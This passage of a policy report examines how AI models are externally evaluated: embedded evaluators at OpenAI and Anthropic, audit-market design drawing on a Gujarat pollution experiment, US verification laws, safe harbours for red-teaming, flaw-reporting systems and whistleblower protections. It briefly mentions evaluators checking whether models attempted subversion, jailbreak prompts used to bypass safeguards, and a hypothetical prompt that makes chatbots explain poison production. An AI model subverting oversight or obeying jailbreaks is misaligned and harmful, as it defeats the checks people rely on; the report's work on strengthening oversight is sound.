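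The evaluators have responded to redaction by insisting on disclosing it. METR, Apollo and Transluce can each say when a redaction affects their conclusions. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from removing something merely because it is unfavourable. These disclosures are a useful warning, but readers still can't see the missing evidence and must trust the evaluator's account of how much was lost.

Other restrictions at OpenAI could keep important findings from the public. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. An internal model was behind most of the July attack, and under these terms Transluce could not publicly report a similar problem in such a model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That gives OpenAI's overseers a chance to act, but other developers and governments will not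 know about the findings unless OpenAI tells them.

Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal. This restriction is sensible because employees can be mistaken or only partly informed. But conversations with staff are a large part of what evaluators gain from working inside a company. METR's team learned about the agents' earlier message boards that way.

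OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Its September principles included time to fix problems before evaluators disclose them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers have long given companies this time, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The argument is weaker for a finding that a model deceives its users, because attackers can do little with it. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce accordingly distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which it reports to the developer in advance, from most flaws in a model's behaviour.

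### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei defended embedding evaluators by pointing to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. In its October announcement, Anthropic compared METR's team to these resident examiners. Both groups work on the premises and see confidential material, but bank examiners have legal authority.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by the blogger SE Gyges, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. Anthropic can decline to renew METR's access, and METR has none of the powers that federal law provides for overseeing national banks in the United States. Bank examiners can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. The bank pays fees to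 the agency but cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it publishes its findings. Examiners' reports are confidential, so the public rarely learns what they found unless a bank fails. But publication is also the only pressure METR can apply, so redaction matters more for METR than it would for an official who could order the company to change.

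Giving evaluators legal power would not solve every problem. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made sure that the bank fixed them quickly enough. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by the finance professor David Beim found its staff too deferential to the banks they supervised. If public officials with secure jobs and the power to issue orders can become too deferential, so can evaluators who work inside an AI company as its guests.

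As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee be accountable for the company's response to each finding, and that evaluators be able to take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, eventually, to a government body. Transluce can already raise concerns with OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but it has no route to a regulator. Even if it had one, the government would need the authority to act on those concerns.

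### Who the evaluators are and what they are asked

Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to decline the job. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against capture, but familiarity tends to have subtler effects. An evaluator who likes and respects the company's staff may accept a reassuring explanation without asking for proof.

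Some critics suspect the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. The same evaluator might be too lenient because of friendships with a company's staff and too ready to see danger because of a prior belief in catastrophe. But excluding everyone with such ties might leave hardly anyone with the skills to do the work.

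In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which asks companies to use several evaluators with different views and expertise and to let them say where they disagree. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and that their pay should not depend on their findings.

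OpenAI's choice of four organisations partly meets the request for variety, but some of the appointments are harder to reconcile with the condition about other business. Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt its models, so it has more at stake than an evaluation fee. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to discuss buying it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like ordinary contract work. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and informing them may well make the models safer, but it does not give the public much of a check on the company.

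Even a fully independent evaluator can be limited by the question it is asked. OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. This makes OpenAI state what it believes and allows those beliefs to be tested, but it also directs attention to dangers that OpenAI has already thought of. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but it needs further agreement to follow evidence into a different run.

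Kalkar and colleagues object more generally to the focus on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They warn that evaluation on developers' terms will come to seem normal and will serve developers' needs first. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. An employer who uses one of its models to screen job applicants would learn little from these assessments about whether the model treats applicants fairly.

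## Who chooses and pays the assessor: American verification laws and an audit experiment in India

METR and Transluce take no fee from the developers they assess. Philanthropy has helped to pay for work of this kind, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls it too unpredictable and too small to support assessment on a larger scale. Most proposals for making outside assessment routine would have the developers pay for it. Companies in other industries have paid for their own inspections for decades, and there is good evidence of what happens when they also choose the inspector.

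### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when doing one properly would typically have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

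Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half of the plants under new rules for two years and left the other half under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

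- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
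- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported only 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

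Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. This estimate is less certain than the one for honest reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

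The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator threatening to close plants or cut off their electricity mainly when they were far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit. An AI developer that expects no penalty would have much less reason to respond, which may help explain why the Belfer Center's researchers found so few public responses to serious findings about AI models.

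The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's government was convinced enough to extend random assignment across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research centre, J-PAL, software now picks the auditor so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. J-PAL gives no figures for the audits' accuracy since 2015.

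### Sponsorship bias in medicine

Medical research offers a much larger body of evidence, though none of it comes from randomly assigning sponsors to studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

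Companies may sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work, which would produce some of this gap without bias. But Cochrane also found that sponsored studies were less likely to draw conclusions that matched their results, which is harder to explain without bias.

The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for flawed methods, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. So the bias probably comes from something the checks don't cover, such as the choice of what to compare a drug with. An AI assessor could likewise run every test correctly and still favor the developer by choosing tests the model was likely to pass.

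More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Because industry paid for at least part of every trial, these figures don't show how often fully independent trials would have favoured the same products.

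### How far the evidence applies to AI

AI assessors who hope to be hired again face much the same incentive. But the Gujarat reform relied on a clear standard and a good supply of auditors, both of which AI assessment mostly lacks.

Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Two teams with the same equipment could sample the same chimney and compare numbers, which made the back-checks and the accuracy bonus possible. Nobody has such a number for the risk that a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, and they list the validation of risk estimates among the field's open questions.

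Back-checks could still work for narrower questions. If an assessor reports that a model failed to break into a particular test network, a second team can repeat the test, as long as the developer keeps that version of the model available. A judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate overall would be much harder to back-check, because two competent, honest teams might disagree about it.

In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. AI has far fewer qualified assessors, and excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave only one or two. Assessors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in complex fields such as financial auditing, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

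### Independent verification organisations

The main American proposal for organising this market is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets stated safety criteria. A government agency, or a body it recognises, decides who is qualified. The IVO then does the testing, so the government needs fewer technical staff.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO's finding should apply only to one version of a system in one use. If the developer updates the model or a customer uses it for something else, someone should reassess it. This is reasonable, but leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a certificate could be out of date soon after the IVO issues it.

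Several states passed laws on outside assessment in 2026, and members of Congress proposed two federal ones. In the table below, the California entry is based on the text of the law, and the others are based on a comparison by Kalkar and colleagues. A dash marks information missing from their comparison.

| Law or proposal | Who licenses assessors? | Is assessment compulsory? | How often? | From when? |
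|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed in September | The state's Government Operations Agency | No | No schedule | The agency must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed in May | The Department of Consumer Protection, which can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot | No | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted in July | No body named | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yearly | 2028 |
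| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June | Mainly the federal testing centre, CAISI | – | Twice a year | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July | The Department of Commerce | Yes, for very large frontier developers | Every six months | – |

California's law mainly regulates who may call themselves an IVO. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to show technical expertise and explain how they manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also create a procedure to suspend or remove IVOs that break the rules. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but those that do can choose which one and pay it market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

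This looks like the old system in Gujarat, where the client chose and paid the auditor and the state could withdraw a certificate. The ban on paying for results is useful, but it doesn't address an assessor's hope of being hired again. California does require each IVO to report yearly on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. Another new law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. These measures should at least make it easier to see when an assessor depends heavily on one client.

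According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have had the state's attorney general choose the certifying bodies. If someone sued a developer over injury or damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

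Without the legal protection, developers have less reason to seek an assessment voluntarily, but they also have less to gain from finding a lenient assessor. Removing the protection was probably wise while the state had no tested way to tell good assessors from bad ones. Fathom, the group that the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the bill's source, has also promoted IVOs elsewhere. Connecticut's version still gives verified companies some "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

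Of these enacted laws, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo an assessment. It requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but names no body to license them. Presumably each developer will choose its own auditor. It may take a dispute to settle what "financially independent" means, but an auditor that earns most of its income from one developer's yearly fee would have trouble meeting a strict definition.

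The federal discussion draft would override some state laws on AI and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade cautious firms to enter a new and risky market, but it would also let an IVO do careless work without fear of being sued.

As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of these measures has an outside body assign assessors or pay them from a common fund, both of which were central to the Gujarat reform. Kalkar and colleagues make a similar criticism of the White House accord, which they regard as self-regulation.

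### Four ways to pay

In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses an assessor, agrees the scope and price, pays a direct fee, and receives the report. This is quick and requires no new institution, but it leaves the whole conflict of interest in place. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can remove part of that conflict by ordering a firm to undergo an outside review and appointing the reviewer itself, though the firm still pays.

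A government could instead pay assessors from its public budget, as employees or contractors. This would remove developers' financial hold over the assessors but give politicians one. Public bodies also face budget cuts and pay limits, which make it harder to compete with AI companies for staff. American drug regulation combines public assessors with private money. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's product reviews. The agency's staff judge the evidence, but companies still sponsor many of the trials that produce it, so sponsorship bias can enter before the review begins.

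Insurers, by contrast, lose money when an assessor misses a danger. Koivula and Tlaie trace the idea of combining insurance with inspection to a steam boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than twenty businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection companies, which now certify cars and medical devices. An AI insurer could offer lower premiums to developers that pass a credible assessment.

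Boiler explosions, however, happen one at a time and often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. An AI failure could affect many countries at once, and insurers have little experience to base prices on. A developer also has little reason to insure against damage that no court would make it pay for. Koivula and Tlaie accept that insurance would need clear liability laws, so it is more likely to support another system than to replace one.

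The remaining option is a levy, in which developers pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a voluntary version, in which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory one, partly because of the experience of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

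### Following one developer's fee

Suppose that a developer spends $40 billion on AI infrastructure in a year. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula it would owe $20 million. Kalkar and colleagues would base the fee on how much assessment the company's models are likely to need, but the sum will do as an illustration. In their design, the money would move as follows:

1. The developer pays in advance, as the law requires. A separately governed fund administrator collects the money, and a publicly accountable body approves its fees and budget.
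2. The $20 million joins the payments from other companies. Most of the pool might go to ordinary assessments, with some kept for repeat tests and incidents, for developing methods and training new assessors, and for public reporting and administration.
3. When the developer has a model that needs assessment, licensed IVOs submit plans setting out what they would test, how, and what access they would need.
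4. An independent committee first rules out any plan that is technically inadequate and then compares the prices of the rest. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work among them. The developer can object to an IVO that has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it cannot pick one.
5. The administrator pays the IVO in stages, for example when it has collected its data and when it delivers its report. The administrator does not see the findings, so it cannot reward a favourable one.
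6. The full report goes to the developer and to the body that licenses IVOs. That body checks a sample of assessments, and can make an IVO redo unsupported work at its own expense.

The developer has no say over which IVO receives the money, so the design addresses the main cause of false reporting in Gujarat. However, it has no equivalent of Gujarat's accuracy bonus, which would be hard to add without an agreed way to measure accuracy. The committee's discretion is another weakness, because a committee that weighs competing plans is easier to lobby than software that assigns auditors at random. With so few specialists, though, some human judgement is probably unavoidable.

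A pooled fund also works best with many contributors. If four or five companies supply nearly all the money, they can jointly press for lower fees or a narrower remit, even though none of them can punish a particular assessor. The law would have to protect the fund's income as well as its choice of assessors.

### Levels of assurance

Changing who pays the assessor does not show the public how thorough an assessment was. One assessor might spend a week sending questions to a model while another spends months examining the company's records, and both could call their work an independent audit.

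Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's own statements, and examine how the whole organisation manages risk. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

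Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Even a good audit therefore could not yet rule out that a developer had deliberately misled the auditors about something important. Stating this limit in the audit report would help buyers, insurers and legislators.

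Under the proposal, auditors would test models and also examine computer security, models that a company uses only internally, and how its managers make safety decisions. Each conclusion would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stopped being true. This suits frequent releases better than a yearly certificate. Auditors could periodically examine slow-changing matters such as management in depth, use automated checks to follow changes to the model, and return after a major release or incident.

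The levels do not settle who should pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They leave alternatives to payment by the audited company as future work, to be "urgently explored". Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain business from a larger audit market. Their expertise is a good reason to take the technical advice seriously, but a weaker reason to accept their view of how much auditing is needed.

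### Capture, cost and the shortage of experts

Developers that cannot influence a licensed assessor might try to influence whoever licenses it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that separate bodies set the rules, license the IVOs, assign and pay them, and settle disputes, so that no single body would be worth capturing. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002.

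Dividing the work has drawbacks. Every new body needs people who understand frontier AI, and many such people will have worked for developers or hope to. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their design do not yet exist or have no mandate for this work. A state could start with a smaller version, in which the agency that licenses assessors also assigns them and only the money passes through a separate fund. This would be less elegant but would keep the most important feature of the Gujarat reform.

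The direct expense looks manageable for the largest developers. Koivula and Tlaie say that their proposed contributions are similar to what big American companies pay for financial audits. Smaller companies would need lower fees, which could be set on a sliding scale. For a frontier developer, delaying a release by several weeks might cost far more than the fee. In Gujarat, the researchers' rough estimate was that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Nobody can make the same estimate for AI with any confidence, because the benefit depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how often an assessment would prevent one.

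The shortage of experts is a more serious obstacle. Kalkar and colleagues recommend professional certificates, grants for new assessors, and joint teams where no organisation has all the skills. They also borrow from forensic science the idea of slipping test cases with known answers into an assessor's ordinary work. For instance, an examiner could plant a flaw in a model and see whether the assessor found it. Such tests would partly make up for the lack of back-checks.

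Training assessors takes time, and the Illinois requirement begins in 2028. If a law requires more assessments than qualified people can do, firms will use checklists instead. Legislators can reduce this risk by starting with the few largest developers and the questions that assessors already know how to test. They can also follow Kalkar and colleagues' advice to accept "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that an assessor who can't get the necessary information or has no reliable method doesn't have to choose between pass and fail.

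### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Kalkar and colleagues' objection to the focus on catastrophic risks also applies to the new legislation, since the Illinois law and both federal proposals concentrate on those risks. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, would have the government act only on an imminent danger that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most of the harm AI does today is far below that threshold.

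When assessors are scarce, there is a good case for putting catastrophic risks first, because catastrophes may be irreversible and a school or hospital that buys an AI product cannot investigate those risks itself. But schools and hospitals also need evidence about the products they buy. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor built on a frontier model. To find out whether it helps children learn, an assessor would need technical information from the developer, records from the school, and some knowledge of education.

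Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that promote or carry out evaluations of AI in everyday use, so they have a professional interest in this argument. Their point is still sound, and the two aims are compatible. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover dangers such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, as well as cyberattacks and stolen models. California's and Connecticut's laws are also broad enough to include ordinary products, but both let companies decide whether to have those products assessed.

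## Legal protection for outside researchers and company insiders

Outside researchers and company employees may discover dangers in AI models even though, unlike auditors and embedded evaluators, they have no mandate to look for them. Outside researchers test public models without being asked by the developer, and employees see how their company builds and uses its models. The researchers are independent of the developer, but it can close their accounts. Employees know far more, but they depend on the developer for their salaries and have often signed confidentiality agreements.

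### What a researcher risks

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which its terms of service usually forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms ruled out most research of this kind, including the use of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). A company could sue the researcher or close their account without an appeal.

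"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it made opening a new account hard by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

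Losing an account can end a researcher's other projects too. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers therefore studied milder attacks than they would have liked, or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had done such research, including Longpre and colleagues themselves. It omits anyone the rules had deterred completely, so it may understate the problem.

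Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits against people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite involve conventional computer security. But AI researchers had some reason to worry, because in early 2024 OpenAI argued in court that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright case.

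### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers acting in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two such promises voluntarily.

Under the legal promise, the company would not sue researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. Under the technical promise, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended unfairly. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

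The most important condition was that the company could not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but they alone decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so anyone with an embarrassing finding would have had little protection.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. Leading developers had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had done so.

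Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not protect criminals who call themselves researchers, because protection depends on what a person did. Someone who steals data or sells an attack has broken the rules and can't claim protection afterwards by calling it research. This test works well in lawsuits, where a court can look back at the person's conduct. It is harder to apply to account bans, because a company may have to decide within minutes, when a researcher and an attacker are typing the same thing. A later ban also can't undo any dangerous help the model gave before anyone reviewed the account.

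For this problem, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, give them access through traceable accounts, and answer for any misuse. Companies unwilling to share control over access could instead let researchers appeal a suspension, preferably to independent reviewers. For the most dangerous tests, vetting in advance seems better, since an appeal only helps the researcher. But a company might accept only a few friendly institutions, in which case a safe harbour would protect the researchers least likely to need it.

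### What companies and governments have done since

In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left some doubt about what the safe harbour protected.

The broadest attempt at a common promise came from HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for organisations to receive and reward reports of security flaws. In January 2026 it launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, covering tests for unintended outputs and ways round safeguards. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to support researchers if someone else does. HackerOne also says that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively, which is close to the 2024 proposal.

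However, adoption is voluntary, and companies still choose which products people may test, so a developer could display the safe-harbour badge while excluding its most important model. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI vets and commissions its own network of outside testers. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good faith as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and expects notice before publication. This policy suits someone looking for a specific security flaw better than someone measuring how often a model gives biased answers.

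American officials have clarified the law without creating a safe harbour. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. It applies only to prosecutors, so companies can still sue researchers.

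In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, refused an exemption from section 1201 for AI research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the petition sought permission to bypass access controls on AI platforms to study their biases. The reasons for the refusal still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office concluded three common techniques do not violate section 1201 even without an exemption: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and bypassing limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

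Researchers can cite that reasoning if a company threatens them under section 1201, but it does not protect them from other laws, such as the computer-misuse act, or stop the company from banning the new account too. Other techniques, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, may still be illegal. The Librarian grants exemptions for three years at a time, and petitions for the next period closed on 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Unless Congress acts, researchers who need an exemption that nobody proposed by then will probably have to wait until 2030.

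### Getting a flaw to everyone it affects

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need to know whom to tell about a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. One form had four compulsory questions and another had up to twenty. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

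They designed FLARE-AI to replace this duplication with one standard report that can go to many recipients. Suppose that a researcher finds a passage of text that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison, and that the same text works on two rival chatbots. At present the researcher would have to find three companies' reporting channels and fill in a different form for each. With FLARE-AI, the report would travel as follows:

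1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? Here the answers are no, yes and no, so the form treats the flaw as a vulnerability and adds questions about misuse.
2. The researcher describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, but there can be up to 30. Developers told the designers that they need to know the model's exact version and whether the person reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.
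3. The software produces a report that other computer systems can read and sort. The researcher can download it without sending it to anyone.
4. Because the report names the three affected models, the software suggests their developers as recipients, along with security coordinators and incident databases. The researcher decides which of them should get it.
5. Each developer tries to reproduce the flaw and fix it. Under the usual rules for security research, the researcher keeps the details private for about 90 days and then publishes.

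One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long helped software companies deal with flaws that affect several of them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that such centres let organisations subscribe to reports by subject. Researchers would then not need to know who was affected, because Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with the name of one of its Llama models, and a government agency could follow everything tagged as a cybersecurity risk.

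FLARE-AI includes a question about child sexual abuse material because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. People who answer yes are referred to the appropriate authorities and cannot send the material through FLARE-AI. A company's safe harbour would not protect them from prosecution, since no company can waive criminal law. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue guidance and, where appropriate, create legal protection for responsible testing in this area.

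In conventional software, reports from outsiders have led companies to release fixes much faster. AI flaws are harder to handle because a model may give different answers to the same prompt, and its developer may change it without telling users. FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. FLARE-AI also does not oblige anyone to act, and the Belfer Center's count suggests that many serious findings would get no adequate public response.

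Easier reporting may also bring more bad reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions wasted much of their time. A system that sends one report to many organisations could make this worse, because each would have to check the same worthless claim.

FLARE-AI's early questions help recipients sort reports, but they do not show whether a report is true. At a public testing event at the 2024 DEF CON security conference, participants had to support their claims with statistically valid evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. Applying such strict rules to every report would deter ordinary users who had noticed something important but could not prove it. It would make more sense for a coordinator to check each report once before forwarding it, and to ask for stronger evidence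 only when the claim would require several companies to act.

A collection of unfixed flaws would also be useful to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but somebody else, such as CERT, would then have to track whether the three developers had fixed the chatbot flaw.

### Agreements that keep employees quiet

Employees can see dangers that no outsider could test for, but their contracts may prevent them from speaking. A non-disclosure agreement bars them from revealing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secrets.

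In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI apologised, said it would not take back anyone's shares, and released most former employees from the agreements.

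The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. Most controversially, they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

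Their main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An employee who correctly believed that a model was dangerous might therefore have no legal protection.

### Who the new laws protect

A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended both whistleblower protection and safe harbours for outside evaluators. Of these two measures, California's legislature adopted only whistleblower protection, in SB 53, the frontier AI law that the governor signed in September 2025. The table compares SB 53's protections with European law and a bill in the US Congress.

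| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
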